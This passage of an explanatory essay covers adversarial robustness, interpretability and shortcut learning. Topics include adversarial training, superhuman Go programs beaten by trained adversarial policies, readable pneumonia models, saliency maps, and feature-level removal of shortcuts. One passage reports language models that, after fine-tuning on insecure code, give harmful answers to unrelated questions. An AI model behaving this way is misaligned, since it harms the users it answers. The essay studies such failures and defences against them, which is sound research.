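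In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%. Accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly, so the defence doesn't always make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Defending an image model against tiny deliberate changes nearly always makes it less accurate on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. When the two models had exactly the same design, the defended ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Only two of the 186 were more accurate than the ordinary model they were compared with, both by less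 than half a point. Training a defended model also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to search repeatedly for a damaging change to each picture as the model improves.

Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, for each colour value. Such changes cut the accuracy of an ordinary network trained by Crawford and colleagues from 94.1% to 0.7%. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best defended models improved from 44% to 71% accuracy under attack in about six years, often by using very large models and very large amounts of computing. The top model on the public leaderboard RobustBench, with 73.7%, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). It was trained with 300 million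 extra synthetic pictures, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The model scores 93.7% on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

Such scores are upper limits because the attacks an evaluator tries may not include the worst one. The second-place model scored 75.3% in the standard test, which would have put it first, but stronger attacks reduced its score to 73.1%.

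Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label altered pictures that had fooled their model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%. People miss some because changes within the 8/255 limit can leave a picture that no longer clearly shows the object in its label. The best model is right about 74% of the time under attack, which puts it about 16 points behind people. The researchers predicted from how robustness had grown with model size and data that models would level off near 90% too, but that getting there by scaling up alone would be impractical.

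The protection also weakens outside Δ. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, a defended network scored 61.6% under changes of up to 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Part of that drop is reasonable, because larger changes can start to hide the object. But a developer has to choose Δ in advance, and an opponent can use changes outside it.

### Pictures that only the model can read

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual question. Instead of slight changes that make a model wrong, he studies drastic changes that leave it right. For a picture x with correct label y, he looks for an altered picture x′ such that

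distance(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

where ε is now large. The results look like coloured noise, but the model still gives the original label with almost complete confidence.

He measured the gap between people and models by showing five volunteers CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures. They recognised about 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they mostly chose "cannot tell". The model's accuracy was 100% throughout because the study kept only pictures that the model still labelled correctly.

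The pilot is tiny, with only 12 judgements at the highest level of alteration. Random noise of the same size was about as hard for the volunteers, so their results don't show that the structure of the changes confused them. A second model, not used to create the pictures, still recognised 48.5% of them. The experiment does show that a model's confidence reveals little about whether its input makes sense. Two common monitoring methods based on the model's outputs flagged none of these pictures. An adversarially trained network was just as susceptible, so resistance to slight changes gave no protection against drastic ones.

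Adversarial changes can fool people as well as models. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes evidence that pictures altered to fool networks also mislead people who see them only briefly, though people are generally immune with normal viewing time. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial picture, and did better than chance for most of the pictures tested. Guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it, but the result suggests that people can perceive some of what misleads the machine.

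### Beating superhuman Go programs

The same weakness appears in Go, a board game of territory and capture, where every move is visible. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It therefore trained largely on games between strong players with a similar style.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program, but its unusual play led KataGo into serious blunders that ordinary opponents had never provoked. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and a human expert could learn it and win without a computer's help.

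The amateur beats the new program, the new program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, so a single rating of strength can't rank all three. KataGo's rating accurately measured its play against normal opponents, much as an i.i.d. test score accurately measures performance on P. It didn't measure how KataGo would do against an opponent who chose positions because KataGo handled them badly.

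KataGo's developers responded by adding the problematic kind of position to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained the program against new attackers over many rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original strategy, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of it but not the strategy in general.

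Hostile inputs remain an unsolved weakness even for Go programs, which should be relatively easy to defend because the rules never change, every legal move is known and the programs are far more skilled than their opponents. Language models have the same weakness and accept a far wider range of inputs.

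## Why would an explanation help a model transfer?

An explanation can help someone who knows how conditions will differ to spot a pattern that is about to fail, and to change the model or restrict its use in time. It doesn't make the model more reliable by itself. The case for explanations is strongest for models like the pneumonia one, whose mistakes no safe test would reveal. But using an explanation this way requires knowledge about the world that even a perfect description of the model leaves out.

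### The argument in steps

Lipton doesn't set out how an explanation would help a model transfer, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. A test shows how well a model does only in the conditions its cases come from.
2. Developers can't sample every condition the model will meet, because some don't exist yet and others would be unethical to create.
3. An explanation shows which patterns the model relies on.
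4. Someone who knows the new conditions can judge whether those patterns will hold there.
5. An explanation can therefore provide evidence about reliability that tests can't.

For example, the X-ray model that relies on the mark of a portable machine scores 95% at its own hospital. A radiographer who learned that it relies on the mark would know, without seeing any images from elsewhere, that it is useless at a hospital that X-rays everyone on the same machine.

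An explanation can help only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model really does, which post-hoc explanations often fail to do. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if it points to a pattern nobody can judge, such as the faint textures that Ilyas and colleagues found image classifiers using. The person reading it has to know what will stay constant, which is a fact about hospitals or borrowers, not about the model. If people try to game the model, that person also has to know which inputs they can easily change. Finally, someone has to be able to act on the judgement by editing, retraining or rejecting the model, or by limiting where it is used.

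Even with all of this in place, the evidence is usually rough. A doctor who sees the asthma pattern knows that the model will underestimate the risk of sending some patients home, but not by how much.

### A model that doctors can read

The pneumonia data meet these requirements unusually well. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to them is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

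score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The score is the log odds of dying, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. Each f is a curve showing how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the score. These curves can take almost any shape, whereas in logistic regression they have to be straight lines.

A constant of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, the total is −0.85, a risk of about 30%. A doctor can check each of those additions separately.

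Pair terms represent joint effects of two features that separate curves can't. For example, the risk of dying rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The training procedure fits the single curves first, ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps the best. The pneumonia model kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features. Doctors can view each pair term as a heat map.

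This readability came with little or no loss of accuracy. The table gives AUCs for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many small models, so they are hard to read.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
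| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network, though Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that the additive model matched the best neural networks from the 1990s project. The pneumonia scores come from held-out patients in the same dataset, and the readmission scores from the same hospital a year later. Neither set of scores measures how the models would perform once they influenced treatment. The result also comes from tabular data, in which each column means something to a doctor, unlike a single pixel in an image.

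### What the curves revealed

In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that appeared to protect patients, along with asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. The 1990s team missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because its rule-learning system happened to produce no rules about them. Caruana believes that the neural network learned these patterns anyway, and he assumes that they have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

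Other curves exposed problems with the records. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as 0, the value for 91% of patients. If a hospital started recording the actual numbers for normal rates, most of its patients would have values absent from the training data. An i.i.d. test couldn't have revealed this problem, since its cases would have the same zeros.

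The age curve jumps at about 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and how soon they seek care. If that is right, the jump may not carry over to a country with different insurance rules. But they also list overfitting and unmeasured features as possible causes of such details, and the curve can't show which is correct.

Larger models also become impractical to read in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so the team looked at the few that mattered most for individual patients. That can explain why one patient's score is high, but a dangerous pattern could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms.

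### Redrawing a curve

An additive model is easy to change because its terms are separate. Each term's curve averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit the curves on screen. They can flatten a stretch of a curve, replace it with a straight line, make it rise steadily with as little change as possible, or delete the whole term.

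The team used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, so patients with asthma got an average risk. They smoothed a sudden rise between the ages of 86 and 87, which might have led doctors to withhold care from people just below it. The curve also fell steeply after 100, and they raised that part to the level of slightly younger patients. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients used to check the model and made it wrong about two more of them, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. A harmful edit affecting so few patients would have been just as hard to detect from overall accuracy.

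Caruana advises developers to keep a suspicious feature during training and edit its effect afterwards. If they remove asthma before training, related features such as wheezing can take over part of its effect, making the same error harder to find.

It is easier to spot a wrong value in a model than to work out what should replace it. In the earlier invented example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. Deleting the asthma term would move the prediction for an otherwise average patient to about 11%, the death rate in the dataset. That is safer than predicting 5%, but it is still only about half the 20% risk without intensive care. The correct figure can't be estimated from the records because hospitals rarely left these patients without intensive care. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a similar example in 2024. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin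 to every patient with a certain heart condition, its data can't show what would happen without the aspirin.

Medical knowledge also affects the choice of edit. In a model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk fluctuated as breathing became faster than normal. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately fast rates. The physician wanted to keep the plateau because such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The team therefore required only that the risk never fall as breathing got faster.

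People who agree about what a curve shows may still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt got lower scores than those with a little. Five thought this made sense because people without debt may have little experience repaying loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because other features already covered experience and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that the program would let people add whatever relationship they liked.

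Whether a pattern needs editing depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that the unedited pneumonia model would suit an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die with the care they usually get. A triage nurse, who decides how urgently patients need care, needs to know what would happen without that care. The asthma curve is dangerous for the nurse, however accurate it is on past patients.

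### Knowing what stays the same

Research on causation describes precisely what the nurse or the radiographer has to know. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when researchers can apply a treatment effect measured in one population to another, which they call "transportability". Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young people and 30 in old people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. If only 30% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect in New York should be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points.

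The general formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over all values of z

Here z is the age group, y is the outcome, P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The notation do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment x instead of observing who chooses it. The method resembles the reweighting for covariate shift, and the only data it needs from New York are the residents' ages. But the answer of 24 is right only if the drug works equally well in both cities for each age group, and the trial can't show whether it does.

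Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. In Los Angeles, all the old people and none of the young are fluent in a certain language, so the effect appears to be 30 points for fluent people and 10 for the rest. In New York, 70% of people are fluent, and reweighting again gives 24. This is correct if New York's population is older. But if both cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply become fluent earlier, the true effect is still 14, because fluency doesn't change the drug's effect.

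Someone who knows only how many people are fluent can't tell which answer is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion". If the treatment changes z, such as when z is a marker of disease in the blood, yet another formula is correct.

One proposal is for researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what, and mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both populations. If every variable is marked, nothing learned in the first population can be carried over to the new one. The diagram shows the assumptions so that others can dispute them, but people still have to supply them from knowledge of the subject.

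An explanation of a model contains no such diagram. If a model trained in Los Angeles relied on fluency, a faithful explanation would show that, but not whether fluency is also associated with old age in New York. It would give an expert a specific question to investigate. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their own curves describe correlations and may change shape if someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model.

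### How explaining affects what people notice

Psychologists have studied whether trying to explain things helps people find patterns that generalise. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) reports experiments in which participants studied eight cartoon robots of two kinds, "glorps" and "drents". Body shape gave the right answer for six of the eight, but a subtler rule worked for all of them: glorps had pointy feet and drents had flat ones.

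The researchers asked 75 people to explain why each robot belonged to its kind and another 75 to describe it. Twenty-six of the explainers found the rule about feet, compared with six of the describers. The describers mentioned feet more often, so paying attention to feet wasn't enough to find the rule. The explainers also did better at classifying robots with new foot shapes, while the describers were better at remembering most of the individual robots. In another experiment, most explainers again missed the rule, but 17 of 60 found it, compared with eight of 60 people who studied the robots however they liked.

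Explaining can also make people cling to a pattern that is only mostly true. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn two categories of vehicle, one suited to cold climates and one to warm. In one version, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern, but people could still classify them all correctly by remembering each vehicle's colour. After up to 15 rounds with feedback, 52% of those who explained had never classified all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who just thought aloud. In a second experiment, about who gives to charity, explainers again made more errors when the patterns had exceptions, including in the last round.

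People's prior beliefs affect which patterns they find. In Williams and Lombrozo (2013), *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, some participants saw robots labeled "indoor" and "outdoor" instead of with nonsense words, which made it easier to see why foot shape might matter. Participants who saw these labels while also explaining were the most likely to find the foot-shape pattern. The researchers count any belief as prior knowledge, true or false, so a mistaken expert might be drawn to the wrong pattern in the same way.

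These experiments are only indirect evidence about machine learning, because the participants explained simple categories themselves, whereas a doctor reading a model's curves examines patterns a computer has already found. Still, the risk of overgeneralising seems relevant to editing. When Wang and colleagues raised the model's predicted risk for patients over 100, they were applying a sensible general rule, that risk doesn't fall with extreme age. Caruana and colleagues also think the fall is probably an artefact of having so few patients that old, but they mention that people who live that long may be genetically unusual, in which case the edit removed a real exception.

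### Transfer without transparency

Lipton gives reasons not to expect too much from transparency. People are his standard for good transfer, yet they have none of the kinds of transparency he describes. Nobody can work through a brain's calculations or say what each part contributes, and the process by which people explain a decision may be separate from the one that produced it. GPT-6 Astra also coped with unfamiliar games, though nobody could read its workings. Transparency doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the asthma rule was transparent but would have failed if doctors had followed it. Explanations may still help people find out whether a model will transfer, but a developer can't treat readability as a sign of reliability.

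Choosing a simple type of model doesn't guarantee readability either. The model can be very large, and Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks. A doctor can judge whether the effect of blood pressure will be the same at another hospital, but may not be able to do so for a feature that combines 30 measurements. Lipton therefore asks researchers who call a model interpretable to say what they mean by it.

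The most useful sense for judging transfer is probably that each part has a plain meaning. A doctor can see that the asthma curve points the wrong way without being able to calculate the whole score by hand. Lipton also suggests that proofs about how the training procedure behaves may give some confidence when a system has to retrain itself on new data. That confidence is limited when the data react to the model, since the road forecasts swung between extremes even though each retraining found the best fit.

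Finally, Lipton worries that people may give up accuracy for transparency without good reason. Doctors might trust a readable model sooner, but patients would be worse off if it made more mistakes. He warns that a demand for transparency can be a concession to "institutional biases against new methods". With the pneumonia data, additive models largely removed the need to choose between accuracy and transparency. For images and text, the most accurate models are usually neural networks, and finding out what they rely on generally requires post-hoc methods.

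## Do explanations find, fix or forecast failures in practice?

Explanations of neural networks have exposed shortcuts, and removing those shortcuts has sometimes raised accuracy under distribution shift by 30 percentage points or more. They are much less dependable at revealing a shortcut that nobody suspects. Researchers have also used a network's internals to forecast how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, but so far mainly in small networks that they trained for the purpose.

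### How a saliency map works

A saliency map scores each pixel of a picture by how much it matters to the model's answer and shows the scores as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the model's score f for a class changes when pixel p changes:

S_p = |∂f/∂x_p|

This measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. Suppose a model adds 3 times the brightness of one pixel to 0.5 times the brightness of another, and the two brightnesses are 0.1 and 1. The first pixel has the larger gradient, but it contributes only 0.3 to the score, while the second contributes 0.5. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share R_p, with

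Σ R_p = f(x)

In the example, the shares would be 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to the full score of 0.8.

Other versions are designed to produce a cleaner picture. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

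### Horses and chest X-rays

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was in fact reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image. Both scored very well on the usual test, including on horses. The LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, but for some pictures the maps for the older classifier highlighted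 the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a text tag there that named their source and that nobody had noticed.

The researchers then checked the explanation by changing the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

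Inspecting thousands of heat maps one by one is impractical, so the team also built SpRAy, which groups similar maps. It easily found the source tag, as well as a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps by eye. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, which was usually plain blue because aeroplane photographs have sky at the edges.

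Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), DeGrave and colleagues combined saliency maps with networks that generate altered images, and found that the models relied on areas outside the lungs to classify most X-rays.

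The way people had assembled the data made shortcuts likely. In the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021), Janizek calls the problem "worst-case confounding", in which a model can succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from. The dataset in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, for example, contained 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The X-rays in the second group were all taken before COVID-19 existed, so a model could use any difference that had arisen since then to tell the groups apart.

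DeGrave and colleagues add that a model can pass a test on data from other hospitals by relying on a shortcut that also works there. Explanations can reveal such a shortcut, which is an advantage over external testing, though the researchers already suspected a shortcut before they looked for one.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't already suspect a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, the model had to estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every X-ray in the youngest group. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

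They checked that each model had learned its shortcut by adding the signal to pictures that the model did not already assign to the matching class. They counted a model as a shortcut model if more than 85% of those pictures switched to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever class and signal they tested.

They therefore knew the correct explanation for these models. They used a similarity index to measure how alike two saliency maps looked. The index is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated natural images. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. The table shows results for the tag in the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

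| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged X-ray, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. On X-rays without a tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both models. The other methods' maps differed more, but a developer usually has no normal model to compare with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't show the tag. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

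Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce heat maps. Concept activation measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it can't detect a concept that nobody thought to define. The second method ranks training pictures by their influence on an answer. It, too, helped only if the user chose a test picture containing the signal.

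Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions of a shortcut model gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who knew which shortcuts to look for, only those using concept activation recommended against it, with a median of 2.

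These results seem to conflict with the horse photographs, where heat maps did reveal something unexpected. One difference is that the tests for an unsuspected shortcut used only pictures without the signal, whereas about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so someone who looked at ten of them had an 89% chance of seeing at least one. The test by Adebayo and colleagues is more realistic for rare shortcuts. The blur is a separate problem, because a map can highlight a background without showing what is wrong with it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but it too compares models that have a shortcut with models that don't.

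A plausible saliency map doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites earlier findings that saliency maps look reasonable even for untrained networks with random weights.

### Newer ways of looking

Delzer and Bender (2026) gave SpRAy a harder test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, using small datasets in which a shortcut gave the right answer for up to 98% of the pictures. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When it was a watermark of varying strength, which resembles the original source tag, only 20% of the pictures SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. It failed completely when the shortcut was a person's gender. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to study many plots by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already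 know the shortcut could have done the same. In two datasets, SpRAy grouped pictures by features the researchers hadn't planted, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. These features may also have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

Grouping explanations has worked better for sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collects the moments in recordings that a classifier relies on and sorts them into recurring sounds for people to review. The method reliably exposed shortcuts, both in datasets built to contain them and in datasets that were not. In one case, a model used laughter to predict applause. A person can recognise laughter in a second, but not most faint image patterns.

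For text, a language model can suggest which shortcuts a classifier might be using. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but that doesn't show that a given classifier uses it. In the paper's system, a language model first reads unlabelled examples and writes possible shortcuts as small tests that a computer can run. The system keeps the shortcuts that are associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data. It then edits the pattern out of a sentence without changing the meaning, and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in that answer.

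The classifier BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction, although it had trained on the same data. For classifiers of film reviews and similar text, the system found patterns in the data but none that the models used. The editing step therefore avoids much of the false-alarm problem of saliency maps. The method can find only shortcuts that a language model generates and can express as a rule. BERT and RoBERTa are also small, old models.

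### Removing a shortcut from inside a model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a shortcut from a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so no test on similar data could have shown whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

A single neuron in a language model rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity x as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time:

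x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + error

Here vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. The error is what the dictionary does not capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variation.

To find the features that matter, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss m would change if they set a feature's activity a to zero:

effect ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

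If a feature has an activity of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each extra unit of activity, switching the feature off raises the loss by about 0.6. This approximation saves time because a computer can find the slopes for many features at once. The team used a more accurate version that takes the slope at ten points.

This left 67 features. A person read the passages that activated each one most strongly, checked which words it made more likely, and judged whether it was related to the job. The researchers decided that 55 were not, such as features that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. They could then train the classifier further on the same biased data to repair any damage. The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

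| Classifier | Profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the repair, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its developers had used no such data. Using the balanced labels instead of human judgement to choose 55 features gave the same overall accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst group, at 62.9%. Removing 55 single neurons chosen with those labels brought accuracy on the profession to only 75.5%.

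This is probably the clearest case of using an explanation to fix a transfer failure, but it was easy in some ways. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and anyone reading its features would look out for gender as a shortcut. A radiologist reading an X-ray model's features might not recognise one that reflects a particular scanner.

A later method removes unwanted concepts while the model is learning. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first look for directions in the model's activity, either with a sparse autoencoder or by finding the main ways in which fine-tuning changes that activity, and a person decides which ones represent something unwanted. For a direction v of length 1, they then replace the activity h during fine-tuning with

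h − (v · h)v

This deletes the part of h that lies along v, so the model can't reduce its loss by using that concept. The deletion stops when training ends. One test used language models that learn to write insecure code and then start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut such answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. As with the biographies, somebody had to recognise the unwanted concept first.

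### Correcting a model with altered pictures

Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based corrections for image classifiers with two that use no explanation. The most successful, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then checks what changed. If, for example, a smiling face is still smiling and only the watermark has changed, the classifier was relying on a shortcut. The method then adds the new picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

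The table gives accuracy averaged equally over four groups, one for each combination of the right answer and the shortcut. A classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50%. In all but the last row, the researchers made the shortcut much stronger than usual.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After | Best method without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 61.3% |
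| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 73.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, version 1 | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, version 2 | Hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

An explanation-based method came first in eight of the nine dataset versions. The exception was the second cancer version, in which the colour cast was misleading for only one of the two answers. In that version, the altered pictures did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

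The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who had such a network could use it directly. It was meant to stand in for a human expert, which is reasonable for smiles but more doubtful for tissue samples. The comparison also put the rival methods at a disadvantage, since one of them had only 32 pictures to learn from in most of the tests.

The other explanation-based corrections require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. One of them, which penalises the classifier for reacting to the shortcut, raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with perfect labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. Errors in finding a shortcut can therefore leave a model less accurate than it was before the correction.

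Ravuru and Srivastava had more success with automatic labels. They used their verified patterns to build a balanced set of sentences and retrained part of the classifier on it. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to catch models that judge by overlapping words. In detecting toxic comments, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group reached 70.1%, the same as with human-written labels.

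### Teaching with explanations

Explanations can also go from people to the model. Lampinen and colleagues tried this with simulated agents in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021). In a typical task, an agent saw several objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, some agents also had to predict a sentence explaining the answer, for example that an object was the odd one out because of its colour. The agents did not receive these sentences as input, so they did not need them after training.

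Agents with explanations often succeeded at the harder tasks, which agents without them struggled with. The explanations also influenced how agents generalised. When the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. An agent whose explanations mentioned only colour tended to choose by colour later, when the properties no longer went together.

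The kind of explanation also mattered. In three-dimensional versions of the task, descriptions of the objects' properties worked about as well as the full set of explanations, while comments on why a choice had or hadn't earned a reward helped less. In a task where agents had to run small experiments to find out which property counted, only the comments on rewards led to any learning on their own at the hard levels, and combining both kinds worked better still. These comparisons are tentative because the researchers tested each kind alone in only two runs. The basic result is easier to believe, because the explanations supplied information that the rewards left out. But the explanations came from a program that knew the right answer, and a doctor who is wrong about what will stay the same would teach a model the wrong property just as effectively.

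### Forecasting behaviour on new inputs

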